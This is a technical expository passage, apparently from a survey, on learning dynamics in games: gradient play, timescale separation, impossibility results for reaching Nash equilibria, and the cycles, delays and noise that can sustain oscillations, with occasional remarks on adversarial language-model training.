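$$f(x,y) = -\tfrac12x^2 + 2xy - \tfrac32y^2,$$

with $x$ still trying to lower $f$. At the origin both gradients are zero. Hold $y$ there, and $f$ becomes $-x^2/2$, which falls whichever way $x$ moves. The first learner is at the worst point in its neighbourhood, so the origin is not even a local Nash equilibrium.

Gradient play goes there anyway. The matrix is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -2 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

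whose two eigenvalues are both 1. In continuous time the origin attracts every start, and simultaneous steps of any size below 2 also lead to it.

The path from $(1, 0)$ shows why. At first $x$ follows its gradient outwards, reaching about 1.21, while $y$ rises in response to about 0.61. From then on the term $2xy$ outweighs the benefit of a large $x$, so the first learner's gradient changes sign and both learners return to zero. The second learner's best reply to any $x$ is $y = 2x/3$, which makes the score $x^2/6$. The first learner therefore gains by moving away from the origin only until the second catches up, which makes the origin a local minimax point.

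The duality gap measures how much the two players could gain in total if each changed its own number while the other's stayed fixed. If $x$ and $y$ must both stay between −1 and 1, the gap at the origin is 0.5, because $x$ could jump to 1 and lower the score from 0 to −0.5 before $y$ reacted. A training run can therefore converge to a point where the gap is far from zero.

### Nash equilibria that repel

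Mazumdar and colleagues worked out how much attractors and Nash equilibria overlap in three classes of game. Their results apply to gradient play in which all learners update at once, and they exclude degenerate cases in which second derivatives vanish.

In two-player zero-sum games, every strict local Nash equilibrium is an attractor. The damped game is a typical example, in which the curvature of each learner's loss in its own parameters pulls it towards the equilibrium and the interaction between the learners only rotates the pair around it. However, Mazumdar and colleagues give a family of zero-sum games with attractors that are not Nash equilibria, and the game just described belongs to this family if the players' roles are exchanged.

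When the payoffs are not opposed, both directions can fail. Some attractors are not equilibria, and some equilibria repel. Mazumdar and colleagues' example of repulsion uses a potential game, in which the learners even share a goal. Suppose that both want to lower

$$\tfrac12x^2 + 2xy + \tfrac12y^2.$$

If only one learner moves away from the origin, its loss rises by $x^2/2$ or $y^2/2$, so the origin is a Nash equilibrium. But if $x$ moves to 1 and $y$ to −1, the shared loss falls from 0 to −1. The origin is also a saddle, a point that attracts along some directions and repels along others. The eigenvalues of $J$ there are 3 and −1, and the −1 corresponds to the direction in which $x$ and $y$ move apart.

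Gradient learners follow such escape routes even though their updates aren't designed to find them. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that the set of starts from which gradient play converges to a strict saddle has zero volume. The theorem requires smooth losses and step sizes below one over the largest stretching factor of $J$. The learners can use different step sizes, and the result holds even for random starts in an arbitrarily small ball around the saddle. They extended the conclusion to learners that see only noisy, unbiased estimates of their gradients, which is closer to real training.

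Avoiding saddles does little harm in a potential game. Every attractor there is a Nash equilibrium, and if learners leave a saddle and later settle, they do so at a local minimum of the shared function. In other games, there may be no better point for the learners to reach. Mazumdar and colleagues randomly generated many linear quadratic games, in which several players steer one linear system and each tries to minimize its own quadratic cost. In a large number of these games, the global Nash equilibrium was a saddle, so standard policy-gradient learning would almost surely miss it. With a single player, the same kind of learning reaches the unique solution.

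In a game with partly shared interests, a Nash equilibrium may be unreachable in practice, and we can't tell what a run settled on just from the fact that it settled. In a purely zero-sum game, training can reach strict equilibria in practice, but we still can't tell from settling alone what a run has reached.

### Letting one side learn faster

Learning speeds offer some control over where the run ends. Let $\tau$ be the second learner's step size divided by the first's. Speeding up $y$ does not move the fixed points, because both gradients still vanish in the same places, but it changes the matrix to

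$$J_\tau = \begin{pmatrix} f_{xx} & f_{xy} \\ -\tau f_{xy} & -\tau f_{yy} \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a two-by-two matrix, both eigenvalues have positive real parts exactly when the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the determinant are positive. In the game $-x^2/2 + 2xy - 3y^2/2$ the trace is $3\tau - 1$ and the determinant is $\tau$. The origin therefore attracts only if $y$ learns more than a third as fast as $x$. Below that speed, $y$ responds too slowly to make moving away from the origin worse for $x$, so $x$ keeps moving away.

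The same test gives the following results for four games, each with its fixed point at the origin.

| Score $f$ (first learner lowers it, second raises it) | Kind of point at the origin | Speed ratios at which it attracts |
|---|---|---|
| $\frac{\mu}{2}x^2 + xy - \frac{\mu}{2}y^2$ | Nash equilibrium | all |
| $-\frac12x^2 + 2xy - \frac32y^2$ | local minimax, not Nash | above 1/3 |
| $-x^2 + 5xy - y^2$ | local minimax, not Nash | above 1 |
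| $\frac32x^2 + 2xy + \frac12y^2$ | neither; minimax if $y$ moves first | below 3 |

Jin and colleagues use the third game to illustrate a local minimax point that is not a Nash equilibrium. At equal speeds its learners circle the origin indefinitely, but any speed advantage for $y$ makes them spiral in. In the fourth game, it is the second learner that is at its worst nearby point. The learners converge there at equal speeds, but a sufficiently fast $y$ escapes.

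Fiez and Ratliff (2020) proved in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* that this pattern holds for any fixed point of a smooth zero-sum game with non-degenerate second derivatives. Each such point has a finite ratio above which it always attracts if it is a strict local minimax point and always repels if it is not. Strict Nash equilibria attract at every ratio. In one of their games, with two parameters on each side, a local minimax point starts to attract when the ratio passes 2. In another, a point that is neither minimax nor Nash attracts at equal speeds but stops attracting at the same ratio of 2.

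Jin and colleagues had already established the limiting case, in which $y$ learns infinitely faster than $x$. The eigenvalues then separate into two groups. One group grows in proportion to $\tau$ and describes $y$ moving quickly to its best reply. The other approaches the curvature of $\phi$, so $x$ behaves like an ordinary learner descending $\phi$. In the game with threshold 1/3, a ratio of 100 gives eigenvalues of about 299 and 0.335, the second of which is close to 0.333, the curvature of $x^2/6$.

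If near-best replies can be computed, the two learners do not have to train simultaneously. Jin and colleagues analysed a method that finds a $y$ within $\epsilon$ of the best reply before each step of $x$. They proved that the first learner then approaches points where a smoothed version of $\phi$ is nearly flat. Their bound on the expected squared slope has one term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps and another, proportional to $\epsilon$, that does not shrink.

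These guarantees are local, so they cover only learners that start near the equilibrium. Jin and colleagues showed that no fixed ratio works for every game, since for any ratio there is a game with a local minimax point that does not attract the learners. Fiez and Ratliff give a way to calculate the threshold exactly, but it uses the second derivatives at the equilibrium, which an engineer would not have before training.

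Speed also has a cost. An and Lu (2025), in *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics*, studied quadratic games that include the damped game. They proved that in continuous time the squared distance from equilibrium, with $x$'s part weighted by $\tau$, shrinks at least as fast as

$$e^{-\Lambda\min\{1,\tau\}t}$$

for some constant $\Lambda$ that does not depend on $\tau$. Slowing $y$ down weakens the guarantee, and speeding it up beyond $x$ does not strengthen it. Actual training also has to keep the faster learner's own steps stable, so at large ratios the step size for $x$ must shrink in proportion to $1/\tau$. An and Lu conclude that the two speeds should be comparable.

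That conclusion rests on a guaranteed minimum, and particular games can do better. In the damped game with $\mu = 0.1$, equal steps of any size shrink the distance by at most about 0.5 percent each time. Keeping $x$'s steps at 0.05 and raising $y$'s to 0.5 shrinks it by about 1.5 percent. A moderate advantage in step size for one side can help even where an extreme one would not.

An and Lu found the same dependence on the ratio in games where each player chooses a probability distribution and earns a bonus for randomness. The bonus makes the equilibrium unique. Their proof allows the payoff to be irregular within a limited region if the bonus is large enough and if, outside that region, the payoff is strongly bowl-shaped for one player and dome-shaped for the other.

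Fiez and Ratliff also trained image generators on two photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Making the discriminator learn faster could improve both the images and the stability of training. The best speed ratio depended on how strongly they penalised steep discriminators, and they describe a trade-off between the ratio and the penalty. For language models, the update schedule often sets the speed ratio implicitly. Jin and colleagues note that, for small steps, a ratio of $\tau$ is essentially the same as giving $y$ $\tau$ steps for each step of $x$. Giving the attacker ten updates for every update of the defender therefore also affects which points can attract training.

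### A limit on every training rule

Gradient play misses some equilibria. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) showed in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that, under a strict definition of "lead to", no rule can lead to the Nash equilibria of every game from every starting point.

They consider games with finitely many options, in which players choose probabilities. A rule maps the current pair of strategies to the next, in steps or continuously in time. It must meet these conditions:

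- The next state depends continuously on the present one, with no randomness and no memory.
- Every Nash equilibrium is a fixed point, so players who reach one stay there.
- There is a continuous measure of progress, called a Lyapunov function, that strictly falls whenever the players are not at a Nash equilibrium.
- The measure has the same value at all equilibria that belong to one connected set.

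Their counterexample is a game with three options for each player. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are Nash equilibria. The exceptions are row 1 with column 2, row 2 with column 1, and row 3 with column 3. When two equilibria share a row or column, one player can mix the two options that distinguish them without giving either player a reason to change strategy, so the full set of equilibria forms a closed loop with six edges.

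The loop makes every rule fail. If the measure of progress fell everywhere outside the loop, the rule would continuously squeeze the entire space of strategies into a thin tube around it. This is impossible because the space of strategies is solid, while the tube has a hole through the middle. The rule must therefore fail to make the required progress towards the equilibria from at least one starting point.

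The game is degenerate, meaning that it has more ties between options than a typical game. Almost all games are non-degenerate, and for these Milionis and colleagues give a rule that satisfies all the conditions. The rule picks one Nash equilibrium and moves every other state straight towards it, at a speed proportional to the players' total possible gain from best responses, which in a zero-sum game is the duality gap. However, whoever runs the rule must already know the equilibrium.

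Accepting approximate equilibria does not remove the obstacle. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reports numerical results in which the impossibility persists when each player may be up to about 0.09 short of its best response, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. This covers a set of games with positive volume, so small changes to the payoffs do not always avoid the impossibility. But the result requires the learning rule to stand still at every approximate equilibrium, not just the exact ones.

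Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom helped prove the theorem, have since narrowed its reading in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. They point out that in every game some learning rules reach a Nash equilibrium from every start, such as the rule of moving straight to a chosen equilibrium. In the looped game, that rule violates only the last condition. Some of its paths begin next to one equilibrium on the loop and end at another, and the measure of progress cannot fall along the way if it must have the same value at both ends.

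Biggar and colleagues argue that the remaining barrier is computation. They proved that a fast algorithm can find any equilibrium lying on a given straight line. If someone could quickly compute the direction in which the straight-line rule moves, they could run the algorithm on that line to find the equilibrium. That would mean P = PPAD, so Nash equilibria would be easy to compute, which Milionis and colleagues consider unlikely.

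Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for every rule that reaches a Nash equilibrium in all games and takes little computation per step. The known difficulty of finding equilibria does not settle the conjecture, because such a rule might still need exponentially many steps. They also show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to work.

Many games are not subject to these results. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that when there are many players relative to their options, a simple rule reaches an equilibrium without mixing in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one. That theorem offers little reassurance when there are only two learners. Randomness also helps, because a rule that keeps jumping to random strategies eventually comes arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, though it may take exponentially long. Language-model training samples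 at random and often keeps old opponents, so it falls outside the simplest form of Milionis and colleagues' theorem. They expect the theorem to extend to rules with memory under further assumptions, but leave open how far.

The counterexample is also not zero-sum. Milionis and colleagues cite several methods, including the extragradient and optimistic updates mentioned earlier, that provably converge to Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many options. The impossibility theorem is therefore no reason to expect failure when an attacker and a defender have exactly opposed payoffs in such a game. It matters more for set-ups such as problem-setting, where the payoffs partly coincide and no comparable general guarantee exists.

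## Oscillations that persist: neutral orbits, limit cycles, delay and noise

A score that keeps rising and falling can come from several kinds of motion. On a neutral orbit, the learners follow a closed path, and starting slightly further out puts them on a slightly larger one. A limit cycle is a closed path with no other closed paths immediately beside it. If it is stable, learners that start nearby are drawn onto it, so its size does not depend on exactly where they began. In a noise-sustained cycle, the learners would spiral in to a stable fixed point if their updates were exact, but random errors keep pushing them away. In chaotic motion, the learners stay within a bounded region without ever repeating their path, and two runs that start almost identically soon look quite different.

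An experimenter can often tell these kinds of oscillation apart by changing one setting and continuing the run. For example, they could change the starting point by resuming from a checkpoint with one learner replaced by an earlier version of itself.

| Motion | Change the start | Shrink the steps | Shorten the delay | Reduce the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral orbit | Its size changes | Any outward drift slows | Any outward drift slows | Its size wanders less |
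| Stable limit cycle | Its size stays the same for nearby starts | Its size approaches a fixed value, unless large steps caused the cycle | It disappears if the delay caused it | It becomes more regular |
| Noise-sustained cycle | Its typical size stays the same | It shrinks | It usually shrinks | It shrinks towards nothing |
| Chaos | The details change completely, but the range is similar | It may persist | It may persist | It stays irregular |

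Changing one condition is often not enough to identify what sustains an oscillation. For instance, limit cycles and noise-sustained cycles both keep their size when the starting point changes. Reducing the noise is the clearest way to tell them apart, and shrinking the steps usually helps too.

### Neutral orbits in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose two learners play rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each keeps three probabilities and adjusts them by the replicator equation, a rule from evolutionary biology:

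$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(v_i - \bar v).$$

Here $x_i$ is the probability of option $i$, $v_i$ is that option's payoff against the opponent's current mixture, and $\bar v$ is the learner's average payoff. An option's probability grows when its payoff is above this average.

The three payoffs $v_i$ always sum to zero, because each of the opponent's options beats one option, loses to one and ties with one. The logarithm of the product $x_Rx_Px_S$ therefore changes at the rate $-3\bar v$. The opponent's average payoff is $-\bar v$, so the logarithm of its product changes at $+3\bar v$. The two cancel, and

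$$x_R\,x_P\,x_S\;y_R\,y_P\,y_S$$

stays constant. This number is largest at the equilibrium, where every probability is one third, and zero when a learner drops an option. Learners that start anywhere in between can do neither.

If both learners start with the same mixture, their mixtures stay identical and move around a closed loop. When they start at 50 percent rock and 25 percent each of paper and scissors, the share of rock swings between 19 and 50 percent. When they start at 80 percent rock and 10 percent each of paper and scissors, it swings between 3 and 80 percent. Identical mixtures tie on average, so the score stays level throughout both runs and a score curve would not show the oscillation.

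Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved a general version of this result in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*. Each learner adds up what each of its options would have earned so far, then chooses the probabilities that maximise the expected total minus a penalty. The penalty usually discourages putting all the probability on one option. An entropy penalty gives the replicator equation, and a squared penalty gives a form of gradient ascent. The two learners can use different penalties.

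For zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every option, Mertikopoulos and colleagues found a conserved quantity of the same kind. With the replicator equation it is

$$-\sum_i x_i^*\log x_i - \sum_j y_j^*\log y_j,$$

where the stars mark equilibrium probabilities. It keeps the differences between the options' accumulated payoffs bounded. The motion also preserves volume in the space of those differences, so Poincaré's theorem applies and from almost every start the learners keep coming back close to where they began, as they did under alternating updates. They need not return exactly, so with more than two independent probabilities the path may never close.

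If some options appear in no equilibrium, the learners gradually abandon them and keep moving among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it involves no mixing.

These results hold in continuous time. The usual step-by-step version, multiplicative weights, multiplies each probability by $e^{hv_i}$ and then divides all three by their sum $Z$. For two identical rock-paper-scissors players the average payoff is zero, so $Z$ is at least 1. Each simultaneous step divides the product $x_Rx_Px_S$ by $Z^3$, so the loops widen towards the edges. Smaller steps slow this drift, as in the $xy$ game.

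Nothing pulls a neutral orbit back to any particular size, so small regular pushes can add up. *Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash equilibrium* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2025) studies matching pennies with payoffs that vary slightly on a fixed schedule. In its example, the equilibrium probabilities move back and forth by only 1/40. The orbits are complicated but bounded unless the payoffs vary at the same frequency as the learners' own cycle. In that case, the equations give swings that widen by about 0.11 every cycle until a probability reaches its limit. A training run that cycles through its tasks on a fixed schedule could in principle amplify an oscillation in the same way.

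### Shapley's six-step cycle

Shapley defined his game by which options each player prefers, so many sets of payoffs fit. Here is one, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If play starts at row 1, column 1, the column player can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by moving to column 2. That leaves the row player with 1, so it moves to row 2. The column player then moves to column 3, the row player to row 3, the column player to column 1, and the row player back to row 1. Play never reaches the three cells where both payoffs are zero.

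In fictitious play the opponent's record keeps growing, so it takes longer and longer to outweigh. The column player leaves column 1 for column 2 when both would have earned the same total. Between two such moments, one lap apart, the two columns must therefore earn equal amounts. If each stay in a cell lasts $g$ times as long as the one before, this condition is

$$-1-g-g^2+2g^3+2g^4-g^5=0.$$

The only root above 1 is about 2.55. Each lap therefore takes about 273 times as long as the previous one, and each stay ends with about 61 percent of all play so far in the latest cell. The records keep circling because recent play always outweighs earlier play.

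Each lap takes the same time if the players forget old moves at a steady rate. In this version, called best-response dynamics, each player's mixture moves towards its current best response at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. With the payoffs above, a lap takes about 5.6 time units, where one unit is the time in which the weight of an old move falls to 37 percent. So two learners can follow the same cycle at very different speeds if one trains against all its past opponents equally and the other favours recent ones.

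Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, give a test for whether a cycle like this is stable. They draw a preference graph, with a node for each cell and an arrow wherever one player would do at least as well by moving from one cell to another. While play stays in a cell, every option accumulates payoff at a constant rate until a new option catches up with the current best. If $w$ lists the accumulated payoffs, the stay changes it to

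$$\left(I + \frac{u\,(e_{\text{old}}-e_{\text{new}})^\top}{W}\right)w.$$

Here $u$ is the vector of each option's payoff per unit of time in that cell, $W$ is the switching player's gain from the move, and $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ mark the options it leaves and adopts. Multiplying these matrices in order gives the effect of a full lap.

The cycle is stable if the lap matrix has one real eigenvalue larger in magnitude than all the others, and if play starting from that eigenvalue's eigenvector visits the cells in the right order and stays in each for a positive time. The eigenvalue is then greater than 1, and in Shapley's game with these payoffs it is about 273, the factor by which the laps lengthen. Apart from borderline cases in which a stay has zero length, the test also rules out every unstable cycle.

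In the four-step cycle of matching pennies, the lap matrix returns the payoff differences to their exact starting values, so every orbit is neutral. Biggar and Papadimitriou show that this is true of all four-step cycles, which is why Shapley needed a game with three options per player.

They also proved that a cycle is stable under best-response dynamics exactly when it is stable under the replicator equation, though the motion differs between the two. Replicator learners in Shapley's game approach the six cells ever more closely and stay near each for longer and longer, so their path never quite becomes periodic.

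Some cycles can be shown to be stable without the eigenvalue test. Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that a cycle in the preference graph attracts replicator learners from nearby if no arrow leads out of it. If such a cycle has more than four steps, it is also stable in the stricter sense that all nearby starts lead to the same pattern. No arrow leads out of Shapley's cycle, because at each of its cells only one player can gain by moving, and only one move brings a gain. The conclusion holds for any payoffs with the same order, so small errors in measuring them would not change it.

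Players can earn more by cycling than at equilibrium. In Shapley's game, each player averages 1 at the equilibrium, where both choose every option a third of the time. At each point on the cycle, one player earns 2 and the other 1, so their total rises from 2 to 3. The best-known example is Jordan's 1993 game, which has three players with two options each. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite a result by Kleinberg and colleagues that payoffs on its six-step cycle can be arbitrarily higher than at the equilibrium.

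This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where the total payoff is fixed. Stable Shapley cycles cannot occur there either. Robinson's convergence theorem rules them out for fictitious play, and the equivalence between the two dynamics extends this result to replicator learners.

### Limit cycles in zero-sum training

Zero-sum games can have stable limit cycles when the learners adjust parameters instead of probabilities over a fixed list of options. For example, Hsieh and colleagues' slightly altered $xy$ game has an attracting cycle at a radius of about 1.15. No point on that cycle has zero gradients, so learners can converge to the cycle without approaching any candidate solution.

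Extragradient updates do not avoid it. In this method each learner takes a trial step and then uses the gradient it finds there. On the exact $xy$ game the learners spiral in to the equilibrium, but Hsieh and colleagues proved that the small alteration can trap them on the cycle. The reason is that the inward pull of extragradient is proportional to the step size $h$, and their theorem lets the steps shrink to zero. For small fixed steps, averaging over a lap gives these approximate squared radii, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the alteration:

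| Update | Squared radius of the cycle |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | $\tfrac43(1+h/\varepsilon)$ |
| Alternating gradient steps | $\tfrac43$ |
| Extragradient | $\tfrac43(1-h/\varepsilon)$, if $h<\varepsilon$ |

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $h = 0.02$, simultaneous learners would circle at a radius of about 2, while extragradient learners would reach the centre. As the steps shrink, all three methods approach the same cycle. Varying the step size is therefore useful, because results from a single step size are weak evidence about the underlying game.

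Another of Hsieh and colleagues' games shows that the start can matter even when the orbits are not neutral:

$$f = x(y-0.45)+\phi(x)-\phi(y), \qquad \phi(z)=\tfrac14z^2-\tfrac12z^4+\tfrac16z^6.$$

The system has a stable fixed point near (0.08, 0.4), surrounded by an unstable limit cycle, with a larger stable one outside it. Learners that start inside the inner cycle settle, while those that start outside it are pushed away and oscillate. Noise makes settling less likely because it can carry learners outwards across the inner cycle. An experimenter would have to try several starting points on each side of that cycle before concluding anything about the kind of oscillation.

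Hsieh and colleagues found that Adam, a popular method that adapts its step sizes, also failed on both games. They left open whether cycles like these occur in large-scale training.

### A cycle that appears when one side is too slow

A limit cycle often appears when some setting passes a threshold. In a Hopf bifurcation, a pair of complex eigenvalues at a fixed point changes so that nearby paths spiral outward instead of inward, and a cycle appears around the point. The bifurcation is supercritical if a stable cycle grows from zero size on the unstable side of the threshold, and subcritical if an unstable cycle shrinks onto the fixed point from the stable side. In the subcritical case, the learners may jump to a large oscillation as soon as the setting crosses the threshold, and moving it back slightly may not stop the oscillation.

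*Game-Theoretic Area Coverage Control with Cooperative-Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems* (Zheng, Pirani and Spinello, 2026) gives an example in which the two sides' speeds decide the outcome. Patrolling agents try to stay close to areas of high risk. The risk comes from moving adversaries, each surrounded by a bell-shaped region of influence, which try to make the patrol's coverage worse. Both sides follow gradients of the same coverage score, rescaled so that each agent moves towards a weighted centre.

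With one agent and one adversary on a line segment, the middle of the segment is a fixed point for both. Write $\gamma$ for the agent's gain (how fast it responds) divided by the adversary's. The eigenvalues at the middle indicate stability when

$$\gamma > \frac{\mu_4}{\mu_2}-1,$$

where $\mu_2$ and $\mu_4$ are the averages of the squared and fourth-power distance under the standard bell curve, cut off at the ends of the segment and not rescaled. If half the segment is shorter than about 1.37 standard deviations of the risk, the right side is negative and the middle is stable at every speed. For a half-length of 2 standard deviations the threshold works out at about 0.83, and for 3 it is about 1.75. Below the threshold the agent cannot keep up, and both sides fall into a chase.

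The middle is a local Nash equilibrium only on the shorter segments. On the longer ones, the adversary would gain by moving away if the agent stayed there, and only a fast enough agent keeps the adversary from gaining by leaving. The same mechanism operates in the game $-x^2/2+2xy-3y^2/2$, whose origin attracts the players only when $y$ learns more than a third as fast as $x$. If $y$ learns too slowly in that game, the players spiral outward without limit. On the line segment, the spiral has to stop growing because the players cannot leave the segment.

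Zheng and colleagues also simulated three agents and three adversaries on a square. The two groups chased each other periodically when their gains were equal, and both settled when the agents' gain was three times the adversaries'. The simulations support the prediction, but the proof covers only one player on each side. It also shows that the eigenvalues cross the threshold, but not whether the new cycle is stable. A standard theorem about motion in a plane partly fills this gap. If the middle is the only fixed point and it repels, players confined to the segment must approach some closed path.

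### Delay

Delay can cause a Hopf bifurcation even when there is only one thing to correct. Let $u$ be the distance of some quantity from its equilibrium, and suppose that a correction of strength $b$ responds to where $u$ was $D$ time units ago:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -b\,u(t-D).$$

Without the delay, $u$ decays smoothly. With it, the correction goes on pushing after $u$ has passed zero.

At the threshold the swings neither grow nor shrink, so try $u=\cos\omega t$. The left side is then $-\omega\sin\omega t$ and the right side is $-b\cos(\omega t-\omega D)$. They first agree when $\omega D = \pi/2$ and $\omega = b$. The equilibrium is therefore stable only while

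$$bD < \frac{\pi}{2}.$$

The period at the threshold is $2\pi/b$, which is four times the delay: the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late.

For a correction of 0.1 per step, the stability limit is a delay of about 15.7 steps, where the oscillation has a period of about 63 steps. Training in whole steps changes little, since a delay of 15 steps is stable and one of 16 is not. Delays below about 3.7 steps do not cause repeated swings. Between 3.7 and 15.7 steps, the quantity overshoots but still settles. If a training log shows swings with a period about four times a known lag, the lag is a plausible cause, and shortening it would test this directly.

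Two learners that already circle each other tolerate much less delay than the rule $bD<\pi/2$ allows. If each player of the exact $xy$ game sees where its opponent was a fixed time ago, any delay makes the orbit grow. In the damped game with $\mu = 0.1$, the learners start to spiral out when the delay exceeds about 0.1 time units, roughly a sixtieth of a lap.

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, used the single-quantity rule to study a population that reacts to an institution's punishments. A share $x$ of the population behaves in a way that the institution calls radical, which brings an advantage $a$ but may bring a punishment of cost $C$. The chance of punishment $p$ rises with the radical share that the institution observed $D$ time units earlier:

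$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\left[a - C\,p\big(x(t-D)\big)\right].$$

Near the equilibrium share $x^*$, this reduces to the delayed correction above, with $b = Cx^*(1-x^*)p'(x^*)$. A sharper response by the institution increases $b$ and shortens the critical delay. In one numerical example, the equilibrium share is about 63 percent and the critical delay is 0.47 time units. Itkin proved that the bifurcation is supercritical for any S-shaped (logistic) response, so the swings are small and stable when the delay is just above the critical value.

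The simulation ran 240 agents on a network of six communities for 500 steps. Some agents followed a fixed random policy, and others applied a simple threshold rule to the latest delayed alarm. A third group used Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Itkin labelled a run "runaway" if the radical share exceeded 40 percent at any point in the second half of the run. Each percentage below comes from 50 runs.

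| Delay (steps) | Fixed policy: runaway | Reactive: runaway | Q-learning: runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The reactive agents are the clearest case of delay causing instability. All their runs were stable without delay and 90 percent were stable at a delay of 2, but about 62 percent ran away at a delay of 3. The fixed agents' runs never did, because these agents ignored the alarm and so had no feedback to delay. The "runaway" runs had large but bounded swings, and the average radical share in their second half never exceeded 30 percent.

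Itkin attributes the Q-learners' partial resilience to their memory of past punishments. That is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate memory, because Q-learners also explore at random and change their behaviour more gradually than the threshold rule does. Varying their learning rate fourfold changed the results little, which is some evidence against slower adjustment as the explanation.

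The percentages should not be carried over to model training. They depend on the cutoff used to define runaway. At a delay of 20, between 64 and 100 percent of the reactive runs count as runaway, depending on where the cutoff is set between 30 and 50 percent. The simulation's steps also do not correspond to time units in the equation. Most importantly for co-evolutionary training, the institution followed a fixed rule in these experiments, so only one side was learning. In a small exploratory experiment with a learning institution, runaway fell from 32 to 20 percent of runs, while milder oscillation rose from 32 to 40 percent. With 50 runs per condition, the fall in runaway could be chance.

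### Is a frozen opponent a delayed one?

Training in alternating rounds resembles a delay, since a setter that trains for many steps against a frozen solver uses increasingly old information. But the age of that information resets to zero at each swap, because the next learner trains against the other's newest version.

This makes a large difference in the damped game. Let each learner take $K$ steps of size $h$ before the other moves, and let $a=(1-h\mu)^K$ be the fraction of its distance from the best response that remains after its turn. The rounds converge if

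$$\frac{1-a}{1+a} < \mu.$$

With $\mu = 0.1$ and steps of 0.05, the learners can take up to 40 steps per turn and still converge. A constant delay of about 0.1 time units, or two steps, would destabilise the same game. Treating the length of a round as the delay $D$ would therefore greatly overstate the risk of instability.

Long rounds can still make the learners diverge. In this game, divergence begins at 41 steps per turn, and if each learner trains all the way to its best response, every full round multiplies their distance from equilibrium by 100. The effect depends on how far a learner moves during its turn, so a round of 50 large steps might cause divergence even when a round of 1,000 tiny ones could be harmless.

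Hsieh and colleagues' result on alternating updates also covers rounds with a fixed number of steps per turn. If the step sizes shrink over time, such rounds have the same attractors as continuous training with suitably adjusted speeds. A defender that always trains on attacks collected 20 steps earlier, or always faces a copy of the attacker from 20 steps ago, would be closer to a constant delay. Even then, the effect depends on the learning rule, and Itkin cites one class of delayed dynamics in which the equilibrium stays stable however long the delay.

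### Cycles that noise keeps going

Language models sample their outputs, so their updates contain random errors. Near a stable fixed point with complex eigenvalues, each error starts a new inward spiral before the earlier ones have died out. The resulting oscillation can look like a limit cycle, but it would die out without the noise.

The damped game shows how large the effect can be. With $\mu=0.1$ and simultaneous steps of 0.05, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by about 0.9925. If every step also adds an independent random displacement of typical size $s$, the average squared distance settles where the gain balances the loss:

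$$\frac{s^2}{1-0.9925} \approx 133\,s^2.$$

The learners therefore typically stay about 12 times as far from equilibrium as a single error would move them. Each cycle takes about 126 steps, and without noise it would shrink the spiral by only 38 percent, so successive cycles look similar.

Training on larger batches is one way to test for this. Quadrupling the number of independent samples behind each update halves the typical error, which should halve the amplitude of a noise-sustained oscillation and leave a well-developed limit cycle almost unchanged. A neutral orbit has no inward pull to balance the noise, so the average squared distance from the equilibrium keeps growing by $s^2$ per step.

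Noise can also produce apparent oscillation without feedback. In Itkin's simulation, the automatic classifier labelled 8 percent of the fixed-policy runs as oscillating, although those agents drew their actions from an unchanging distribution. Any method for detecting cycles in training curves needs a baseline from runs with fixed policies.

### Chaos, and how common cycles are

Two numbers that change smoothly in continuous time, as in the $xy$ game, cannot behave chaotically because their paths in the plane cannot cross. This argument does not rule out chaos for learners with more parameters or large discrete steps.

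In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) studied how often learning fails to converge in games with random payoffs. They generated 1,000 games with 20 options per player and ran six learning rules from 100 starting points in each. For every game they traced the best replies, as in the walk through Shapley's game, and counted how many options lay on cycles and how many best-reply pairs were pure Nash equilibria. The share on cycles predicted the frequency of non-convergence fairly well, with a weighted $R^2$ above 0.75 for all six rules.

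Pangallo and colleagues describe chaos, rather than simple repetition of those cycles, as the typical outcome when learning fails to converge. They base this partly on earlier work by Galla and Farmer on a rule that gradually discounts old payoffs. Rules without this discounting, including fictitious play and the replicator equation, instead produced orbits in which one option after another became dominant, at exponentially lengthening intervals, much as in Shapley's game.

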